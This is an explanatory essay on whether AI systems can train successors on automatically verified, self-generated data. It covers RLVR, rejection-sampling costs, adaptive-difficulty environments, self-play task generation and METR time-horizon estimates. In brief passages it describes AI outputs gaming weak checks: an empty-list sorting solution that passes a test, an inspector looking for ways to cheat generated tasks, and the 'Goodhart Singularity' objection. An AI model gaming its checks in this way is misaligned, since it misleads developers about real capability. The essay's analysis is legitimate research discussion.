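# Cheap Verification in AI Research and the Case for Self-Generated Training Data

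## What is the argument from cheap verification?

Proponents of the argument from cheap verification claim that AI systems can keep building better AI systems despite a shortage of human data, because they can generate training data themselves. Developers have so far trained their models mainly on human writing, which is in limited supply. In programming, mathematics and machine-learning experiments, though, a computer can often check whether a piece of work is right, and checking takes little work compared with producing it. A company can therefore have its models attempt many tasks and train them on the attempts that pass, without a person grading each one. Proponents apply this to AI research itself, which consists largely of programming and experiments.

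### How language models learn, and from what

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a model text, most of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures the model's prediction error, so a lower loss on text kept out of training means better predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

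The scores can come from people's ratings or from a verifier, which is any procedure that scores an output without a human grading each case, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on scores from a verifier. An RL environment consists of a task, a workspace for attempting it and a scoring rule.

In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the stock of public human text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. They suggested that synthetic data, transfer from data-rich fields, and methods that learn more from the same text might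 allow progress to continue.

There has been no slowdown in 2026, the first year of that window, at least in code. OpenAI measured 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these measurements that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A loss curve alone cannot show whether new data, new methods or more computation caused the faster fall.

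For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were tiny by present standards, and the ratio may not hold for large ones. According to Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of making synthetic data, which is work that machine-learning researchers do without being expert in anything else. An AI system that could take over their job would also take over the making of data.

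Self-generated data means training examples, tasks or reward signals that AI models produce, including the model in training. The purest case is a game. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites this as the model for what optimists hope to repeat. Language models are a less pure case. A model can write mathematics problems in bulk, and its developers can keep the ones that pass a check and train later models on them. Companies also train small models on the outputs of their largest ones, which requires no verifier, so data can be synthetic without being verified.

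A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while computing hardware stays fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the premise of AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. These systems would develop better ones, which would in turn develop better ones, without waiting for new chip factories. Forethought counts nearly everything except the hardware as software, including the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the tools around the finished model, and the techniques for procuring good data. Anyone who forecasts such an explosion therefore has to explain where the data will come from once people no longer supply it, and cheap verification is a large part of the usual explanation.

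### Checking and solving

In a sudoku with 30 of its 81 cells filled in, a program can check a proposed solution by confirming that the 30 given digits are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The rows, columns and boxes require 27 short tests. To find a solution, the program has to choose digits for the 51 empty cells, which can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but it still has to search, whereas the check requires neither a search nor an answer key.

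Proof checkers give mathematics something similar. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. No human referee could read that much, but a person still has to check that the statement at the top is the hypothesis mathematicians had in mind.

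The P versus NP problem, which remains open, concerns whether checking is easier than solving in general. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the problem's algebraic counterpart, the conjecture VP≠VNP, on the same day in November 2026. The argument about training does not depend on either question, because both concern how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit. A training run only requires that checking an attempt take less work than making one on the tasks at hand.

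Unlike a sudoku, many tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Doing part of the checking in advance can make a task easier to check, however. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once a programmer has written test cases that cover it well, checking the next thousand attempts is quick.

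Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It goes on to predict that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei spells out "verifiable" in five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
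- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- The check can rank solutions, where a bare pass or fail could not. (Averaging passes and fails over many examples is a substitute.)

Calling this a law overstates the evidence. Wei does not measure the claimed proportionality, and mainly points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, as Wei also says, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems that meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Because the aim there is to solve one valuable problem, it does not matter whether the system learns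 anything useful for other tasks, but this matters a great deal for an argument about training data.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related point in November 2025. He said that a neural network can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start from the beginning), efficient (the network can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can reward each attempt). These conditions cover the whole environment as well as the check that Wei's list describes, so they are easier to compare with a researcher's job. Fixing a bug in a small program meets all three. A full-scale trial of a new training method is resettable and can be scored by its loss, but it is not efficient, because no laboratory can afford many attempts.

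### The premises

The sudoku and the bug fix show that cheap checks exist. Getting from there to a forecast about AI research takes more steps than short statements of the argument usually display. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Automatic checks can turn a model's outputs into useful training data.
2. Much of AI research has outcomes that a computer can check.
3. These checks are cheap enough to run at the scale of training.
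4. Work that passes the checks is good work.
5. The part of AI research that no computer can check does not hold up everything else.
6. Repeated training on its own outputs does not degrade a model.

Therefore AI systems can produce the data that trains their successors to do AI research, and a lack of human data will not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

The conclusion is only about data. Someone could accept all six premises and still expect no explosion because they think a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments even a large number of AI researchers can run.

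People who call AI research "verifiable" tend to treat the second, third and fourth premises as one, but each can fail separately. Researchers can check whether a new design makes the largest models better, but according to Forethought, training each new generation of AI system could take months, which is a long time to wait for one reward. A check that is available and takes little time or compute can also let bad work through. For example, if a test for a sorting program confirms only that the output is in ascending order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list will pass. The obvious fix is to test that nothing is missing as well, but somebody has to think of it, and there are many more such things to think of when checking a research result.

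The fifth premise concerns research judgment, or taste, which is the ability to choose which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a large part of modern science as specifying a direction, running experiments to get information, and sanity-checking the results. A computer can do much of the checking in the later steps, but it can't check the choice of direction when it is made because there are no results yet.

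Several of the premises are matters of degree, and the consequences depend on which one is weak. If checks cost ten times what proponents suppose, the same budget will still produce data, but less of it. If work that passes the checks is often bad, a company that produces more of it is training its models toward the wrong thing, and extra computation makes the problem worse.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

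A mild version of the argument is common at the AI companies. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each model helps to generate data for the next. Holding this view requires accepting only the first premise and perhaps the last, and people could still choose the experiments.

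Forecasts of rapid progress rely on a stronger version of the argument. According to Transformer's July 2026 article, the optimists expect a sequence like the one in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. AI first becomes good enough at programming and AI research to automate its own development. Within months it generates synthetic data and learning environments for its successors, and develops a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. That algorithm then learns other fields from mostly synthetic data, with a small amount of real-world data to confirm that it works. The optimists expect data to be easiest to get for the first step, since "code is verifiable and the experts are all right at hand."

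Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, gives the most careful defence of the second half of that quotation in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He observes that AI companies have "unfettered access" to the setting in which AI research happens, because it happens in their own offices and data centres. A company that wanted to automate the work of a hospital or a law firm would first have to obtain that access. When a model is bad at some research task, an AI company can study how it fails. It can then have other models think for a long time to write good demonstrations, draft tests and grading rubrics, or design RL environments for the missing skill. Its human experts can help with all of this until AI surpasses them.

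This is a real advantage, and it supports the second premise better than the third or fourth. Access lets a company see everything that happens in a research project, but doesn't give it a quick way to score whether the project was a good idea. Davidson recognizes this and claims less than the optimists in Transformer's account. Forethought's essay concedes that data demonstrating good research taste is much scarcer than data on coding, and that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It claims more firmly that once AI matches human researchers, data problems will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

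Patel now holds the strongest form of the argument. In July, Transformer still listed Patel among the sceptics, as someone who suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI progress in mathematics, where answers can be checked, did much to change Patel's mind.

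The step from mathematics to AI research needs a separate argument, because AI's successes in mathematics tend to be in areas where results can be checked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it produces new concepts. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it will accept an improvement without a theory to explain it. Working through thousands of well-defined questions would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. This reply defends the fifth premise but also depends on the second and third, because the work is useful only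 if a computer can determine the answer to each question without using too many resources.

Two objections come up most often. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, argues that an AI improving itself in isolation would end in a "Goodhart Singularity", where its scores on its own measures keep rising without matching gains in the outside world. The other objection is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes it as a drift toward a blander average when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

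## How does an automatic check turn a model's outputs into training data?

A check passes or fails one attempt at one task. To train a model on these results, a developer has to decide how to use the attempts that pass, whether the failed ones are useful, and where to get the tasks. We assume for now that the check is perfect, meaning it passes every correct answer and fails every wrong one. Real checks often fall short of this, but some difficulties remain even with a perfect check.

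### Keeping the attempts that pass

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, runs the check on every attempt and discards the ones that fail. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the attempts that pass, which means training it further on this small set with the same next-token prediction used in pretraining. The improved model can then attempt the tasks again, and the developer uses the new passing attempts for another round of fine-tuning.

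A model can learn from answers it was already able to give. It picks each token partly at random, so its attempts at the same task differ. If one attempt in five is correct, the model can solve the task, but not reliably. The check adds the missing information by identifying the correct attempt, and training on that attempt makes the model more likely to work the same way next time. Developers hope the improvement carries over to similar tasks, since another correct answer to a solved task is of little use in itself.

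Let g be the cost of generating one attempt, c the cost of checking it, and s the solve rate, the share of attempts that are correct. On average it takes 1/s attempts to get one that passes. The developer pays to generate and check all of them, so

cost per kept example = (g + c) / s.

If an attempt costs $0.01 to generate and $0.001 to check, and the fraction of attempts that are correct is s = 0.2, then 1,000 attempts cost $11 and yield 200 correct answers, at $0.055 each.

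Checking accounts for little of the cost of each kept example. A free check would only lower that cost to $0.05, but a $1 check would raise it to $5.05. The solve rate s matters whatever the check costs, because the total cost of generating and checking an attempt is divided by s. At the original prices, a kept example costs $1.10 when s = 0.01, and when s = 0 there are no correct outputs to keep, however much is spent.

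Developers also use rejection sampling to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had a model with 480 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) attempt software tasks. They removed the failed runs and trained an 80-billion-parameter model on the rest.

### Learning from the failures too

At a solve rate of 0.2, rejection sampling discards four out of five attempts. RLVR trains on the failed attempts too. In its most common form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task G times and earns a reward of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt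 more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, calculate each attempt's advantage when every reward is 0 or 1. If a share s of the group passes, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), and each wrong one has −√(s/(1 − s)). If two of eight attempts pass, each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If six pass, each success counts for +0.58 and each failure for −1.73. The rarer outcome gets more weight, so a model learns a lot from a rare success on a hard task or a rare failure on an easy one.

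Take D to be the average change that would make the correct attempts more likely, minus the average change that would make the wrong ones more likely. The update for the whole group is D times √(s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of attempts that pass. This factor is 0.5 when half the attempts pass, about 0.1 when one in a hundred passes or one in a hundred fails, and zero when all pass or all fail.

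Laboratories vary this method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the factor is then s(1 − s), which shrinks faster as tasks become very easy or very hard. DeepSeek also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

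In every version, a group whose attempts all get the same reward teaches nothing, because every advantage is zero. The developer has still paid for G attempts and G checks. If the attempts are independent, they all pass with probability s^G and all fail with probability (1 − s)^G. The chance of mixed results is therefore

1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G.

The table gives this chance for groups of eight, next to the cost of a kept example in rejection sampling at $0.011 per attempt.

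| Solve rate s | Cost per kept example | Chance of mixed results (G = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.10 | 8% |
| 0.2 | $0.055 | 83% |
| 0.5 | $0.022 | 99% |
| 0.9 | $0.012 | 57% |
| 0.99 | $0.011 | 8% |

The easiest tasks have the lowest price per correct answer, about a cent, but over nine groups in ten would be wasted because the model already gets those tasks right almost every time. Very hard tasks waste just as many. A group of eight costs $0.088, so the developer spends about $1.14 for each group with mixed results at s = 0.01, compared with $0.09 at s = 0.5. Increasing the group size to 64 at s = 0.01 raises the chance of mixed results to 47%, but each group costs eight times as much, so the price of each group with mixed results rises to $1.48.

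### Why the tasks have to get harder

Tasks become less useful for training as the model gets better at them. A task that starts at s = 0.5 is close to ideal, but by s = 0.99 the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Meanwhile, some tasks that were too hard at the start become useful. Even with a perfect verifier, a developer who trains on a fixed list of tasks will see progress slow and then stop.

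*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 RL environments that generate problems of adjustable difficulty. Each environment has a template for the question, a program that fills it in with a new problem, and a program that scores the answer. In the sorting environment, for instance, a higher level means a longer list. Training begins at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level in use, the environment adds the next level, and after a while it starts dropping the easiest ones. This keeps most problems near the limit of what the model can do.

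To test whether adjusting difficulty matters, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication, with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. They recorded the share of problems on which the model's attempts got different rewards. With difficulty fixed at the two lowest levels, this share eventually fell to zero and learning stalled. With difficulty spread over levels 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but was low, since most problems were too hard. Adaptive difficulty kept the share highest and produced better scores on 50 environments that the model had not trained on.

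Their largest comparison started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model whose developers had already trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving. Another 1,100 GPU-hours of training in the 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continued training on the old problems took 3,600 GPU-hours and raised it by 0.49 points. The model is tiny by current standards, and a few points on benchmarks is a modest gain. Still, the old problems already had a working check, so the model had stopped improving for lack of suitable tasks.

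A single environment can generate any number of problems, but more problems of the same kind would not have been enough. Models trained on 256 environments did better on unfamiliar environments than models trained on 16, which did better than models trained on 4 or 1. New tasks therefore have to include new kinds of task, and someone has to think of them. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand. They had tried using the leading models of the time, but these often failed to come up with problems that are hard to solve and easy to check.

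Later systems use models for some of this work. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes one that estimates a model's solve rate on an existing task and then rewrites the task based on that estimate. It turned a file-handling task with an estimated solve rate of 0.747 into a more complex version with a projected rate of 0.497. On another task, merging files in several formats, the estimated rate was 1.0, so rewording the task would have taught the model little.

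### Models that write their own tasks

In self-play, one role, the proposer, writes tasks and another, the solver, solves them. Chess programs get the right level of difficulty almost automatically, because a program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. A language model has no opponent, so the proposer has to find problems at the right level for the solver.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both propose and solve tasks. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this material and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A filter runs each proposed program twice and discards any that crash or give two different results. The only task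 that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward is 0 for a task that the solver always or never solves, and 1 − s for any other task, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The highest rewards therefore go to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that the formula favours moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times, even though the second task is much more likely to give mixed results the next time.

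The method still raised average scores across programming and mathematics benchmarks, by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for versions of the same coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion version scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size trained on human-chosen problems. However, the base model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code in pretraining.

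A model can set problems harder than the ones it can solve because it does not need to solve them itself. In Absolute Zero, the computer finds the answer by running the program. One of the RLVE environments takes a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative. Recovering the original function is usually much harder than differentiating it. For software, a proposer can break a working program. The original program is then a known solution, and the existing tests can check any repair.

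*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* builds a whole training method on broken programs.

In this 2025 work, one role inserts a bug into a real codebase and weakens the tests so they no longer reveal it, and the other tries to repair the damage. When a repair fails, the codebase containing the failed repair becomes a new, more complicated task. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a similar system that builds new bugs from the tasks its solver failed in the previous round. A second, frozen model also attempts each bug, and if it can fix one that the solver cannot, that bug is hard but solvable.

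### Propose, Solve, Verify

The experiment in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, December 2025) comes closest to assuming a perfect verifier. It used Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about Rust programs. Each task is a formal specification, which states what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Passing Verus guarantees that the program meets its specification on every permitted input, rather than just the handful that ordinary tests try, but it guarantees nothing beyond the specification.

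Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The solver, a model of 3 billion parameters, makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool.
2. Verus checks the attempts, and the researchers keep at most one verified solution per specification.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these solutions.
4. They label each specification by its solve rate: easy (0.8 or more), medium (0.2 to 0.8), hard (below 0.2) or impossible (0).
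5. The proposer sees twelve labelled examples and writes a new specification of a requested difficulty. Valid, non-duplicate ones join the pool.

Wilf and colleagues chose rejection sampling over GRPO because Verus, though it never accepts a program that violates its specification, sometimes rejects a correct one. When that happens, rejection sampling only loses a training example, while GRPO would train the model away from a correct answer.

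The pool started with 274 problems derived from human-written ones, though the model never trained on human solutions. Wilf and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One is AlphaVerus, the previous best system, which prompts a model with worked examples and does no training. The other runs the same loop of solving, checking and fine-tuning, but adds no new problems. They also ran their own method without the check on solutions, so the model trained on everything it wrote. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that pass Verus, on the starting problems and on two benchmarks not used in this training.

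| Method | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, no training | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Check, but no new problems | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| New problems, but no check | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| New problems and check | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |

The check and the new problems each help little alone, but together they roughly double the model's score on the starting problems. The MBPP and HumanEval scores are better evidence of general skill, because the model had already practised the starting problems it was tested on. On those two benchmarks, the gains are smaller in absolute terms and the final model still fails most of the time.

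The need for new problems is even clearer when the starting pool is small. Wilf and colleagues started from only the 78 MBPP problems and tested on the same problems. Without new problems, the loop scored 3.8%, which is lower than AlphaVerus scored with no training. With new problems, it scored 36.8%.

Generating more questions raised the score. On the starting problems, going from 4,000 to 32,000 questions per round raised it from 59.5% to 74.3%. In the MBPP experiment, the score roughly doubled, from 22.3% to 44.3%, but this took 32 times as many questions (32,000 instead of 1,000).

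Spreading the questions over more rounds worked better than adding questions to a single round. A thousand questions gave 21.0% in one round and 42.3% over five rounds, while 4,000 questions in one round gave 28.0%. In later rounds, the proposer has information about which problems are hard for the current solver, and the solver can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The proposer controlled difficulty poorly, however. When asked for easy, medium and hard problems, it wrote ones with average solve rates of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.36. For this model, variety mattered more than fine control of difficulty. Removing the difficulty labels from the proposer's prompt lowered the average score by about 6%. Showing it the same fixed examples every time lowered the score by about 11%, because it then wrote far fewer distinct problems.

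Difficulty and variety together still do not guarantee that a problem is worth solving. A proposer can make a puzzle harder by adding arbitrary conditions, and a solver that masters such puzzles may be no better at anything else. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) tried to direct self-play toward useful problems. They selected 146 problems, from a set of 601 programming-contest problems, that their model had never solved, even after ordinary RLVR. The proposer writes an easier variant of one of these, with a solve rate between 0.3 and 0.7, and then a harder version of that variant.

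On a separate set of contest problems, the resulting model solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for a model trained by Absolute Zero and 33.1% for one trained by RLVR on the real problems. Combining the guided tasks with the real ones gave the best result, 34.5%. These differences are small, but the results on the hard problems are more informative. Across three runs, the guided method at some point solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at least once in 100 attempts, while the Absolute Zero model solved none. Human problems were still useful as targets to work toward, but the model needed no human solutions to them.

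### Generated tasks at the AI companies

Most of these experiments used small models, but AI companies report using the same methods on a much larger scale, particularly in programming. The Qwen team generated about 800,000 software tasks by inserting bugs into existing codebases. They kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again, so every task came with a working check and at least one solution. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning across roughly 120,000 environments for programming agents.

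For V3.2, DeepSeek also generated tasks outside programming. An AI agent gathers data on a subject such as travel and writes tools for searching it. The agent then writes a task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. It makes the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the checker to match. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with limits on meals and tickets that depend on the price of the hotel. Checking such a plan is much easier than finding one.

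DeepSeek kept a task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks but keeps some that the model almost never solves. A task that the model solves 1% of the time (s = 0.01) has a 63% chance of passing the filter, but would give mixed results in only 8% of groups of eight attempts. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, the model that DeepSeek tested as the task-writer succeeded 12% of the time, and the best model from any other company succeeded 62% of the time. The agent had thus written tasks that were much too hard for its own model to solve reliably.

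By September 2026 DeepSeek was also training its model to write better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model earns rewards for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. To turn a software project into a task, one agent picks a starting point and decides what a solution must achieve, and another sets up the workspace and the tests. Several more agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts to find errors in the task or ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. The process takes a lot of computation, and DeepSeek's system runs millions of isolated workspaces at once.

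DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm for this stage and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in it to better and more varied tasks and environments. This is the company's judgment of its own work, and it published no experiment that isolates each change. But the judgment agrees with controlled comparisons by Zeng and colleagues and by Wilf and colleagues, in which the training method stayed the same and the supply of tasks accounted for the difference in results.

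It is less clear whether the skills carry over to other tasks. Xiaomi found that training on programming environments also improved its model's results in mathematics and general reasoning. But the Qwen team found that models trained on runs in one agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, did not transfer well to other frameworks. The team also kept generated data to a small part of the mix in the training stage before fine-tuning, because too much can make a model overspecialized and its answers less varied.

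The tasks also rely partly on human work. Qwen's bugs go into code that people wrote, and DeepSeek draws its programming tasks from public repositories and from the coding sessions of its employees and partners, preferring sessions in which the model did badly. Davidson regards this kind of access as the AI companies' advantage in automating their own research, since their staff produce such sessions every working day. But DeepSeek's agents first check whether a computer can run a project and verify the result automatically, and only projects that pass become training tasks.

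## Have models improved most where answers can be checked?

If automatic checks make a model's outputs useful for training, models should have improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check. The record up to late 2026 broadly fits this. It is much less clear that training on checked outputs is the reason, because these tasks have other advantages, and a model can use a check while it works without learning from it.

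Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure. This makes the comparison lopsided, because there is plenty of data on checkable work and very little on the rest.

### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model with a four-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, however long the model takes.

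In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared this measure with what AIs could do on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's suite, but in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that it was about 20 times longer and thought well over 100 times was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, Greenblatt thought the horizon was 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. Together these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work.

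The estimate is based on a handful of large projects. Greenblatt had AI agents work almost unaided on two pieces of software that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to beating a moderately complex commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and poor code. Greenblatt also cites a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes the compiler, a web browser and the porting of a very large game as work that would take people weeks or months.

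The factor of 20 is Greenblatt's judgment, not the result of timing people on a sample of easily checked tasks and fitting a curve. Greenblatt tentatively places the horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, a range far too wide to give an exact ratio.

METR's figure, the other side of the ratio, was uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. According to Understanding AI, METR was running out of tasks that a model fails, which it needs to put an upper limit on the model's horizon. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's figure was too low by that much,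 Greenblatt's gap would shrink from 20 to just under 9, still more than twice what Greenblatt had expected.

The same multiple in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Greenblatt's projects are far longer than 5 hours, so the factor of 20 cannot be converted into an amount of ability.

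### Training on a check and working with one

Both sides of Greenblatt's comparison have a check, but they differ in who can use it. Understanding AI describes METR's own tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, so the gap is not between checkable and uncheckable work.

Greenblatt distinguishes two benefits of checking. First, developers can use the results to train a model or to compare training methods. Second, the AI can check its own work as it goes. For example, it can write a test suite, run its program against the tests, and keep fixing failures until its budget runs out. Some tasks offer only the first benefit. A developer with an answer key can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem correctly, but the model cannot consult the key while it works.

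This gives three groups of tasks: those the AI can check, those only the developer can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Greenblatt thinks the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. On many tasks, AIs make poor decisions or silly mistakes without noticing. When the AI can run a test, it can see that the test failed and try again, so few mistakes cause it to fail the task.

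A simple model, which is not Greenblatt's own, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an AI makes a mistake at each step of a task with probability ε, that it catches and repairs a share d of its mistakes, and that any other mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − ε(1 − d))ⁿ,

which falls to one half when n is about 0.69 / (ε(1 − d)). With a mistake at one step in a hundred, the results are as follows.

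| Share of mistakes repaired (d) | Steps completed at even odds | Gain over no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 1× |
| 75% | 277 | 4× |
| 95% | 1,386 | 20× |
| 99% | 6,931 | 100× |

In this model, the gap Greenblatt expected would arise if an AI repaired 75% of the mistakes that would otherwise have ruined the work, and the gap Greenblatt found would arise if it repaired 95%. Each further improvement in catching mistakes also lengthens the horizon by more than the last. Greenblatt similarly argues that once an AI can recover from nearly all its errors, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before.

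The model fails in one respect, by understating how much shorter tasks must be for an AI to complete them reliably. It implies that the length of task an AI completes 90% of the time (its 90% horizon) is a little under a sixth of the length it completes half the time (its 50% horizon). Greenblatt forecast a far wider gap for the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. Greenblatt attributes most of the failures to differences between tasks. On some tasks, the AI evidently makes mistakes that its tests do not expose, and more rounds of testing will not help with those.

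Only the first of Greenblatt's two benefits supports the argument about training data. An AI that repairs its program 500 times ends up with a better program, but its weights do not change, so it has to repeat the process on the next project. A developer could train a later model on the finished program, in which case the check would have helped produce training data. Until someone does this, the AI's success is evidence of what it can do with a check and enough computation. So if Greenblatt is right about which gap is larger, most of the factor of 20 is weak evidence about whether checks make good training data. The smaller gap, between tasks that only developers can check and tasks that nobody can easily check, would be better evidence, but Greenblatt does not estimate its size.

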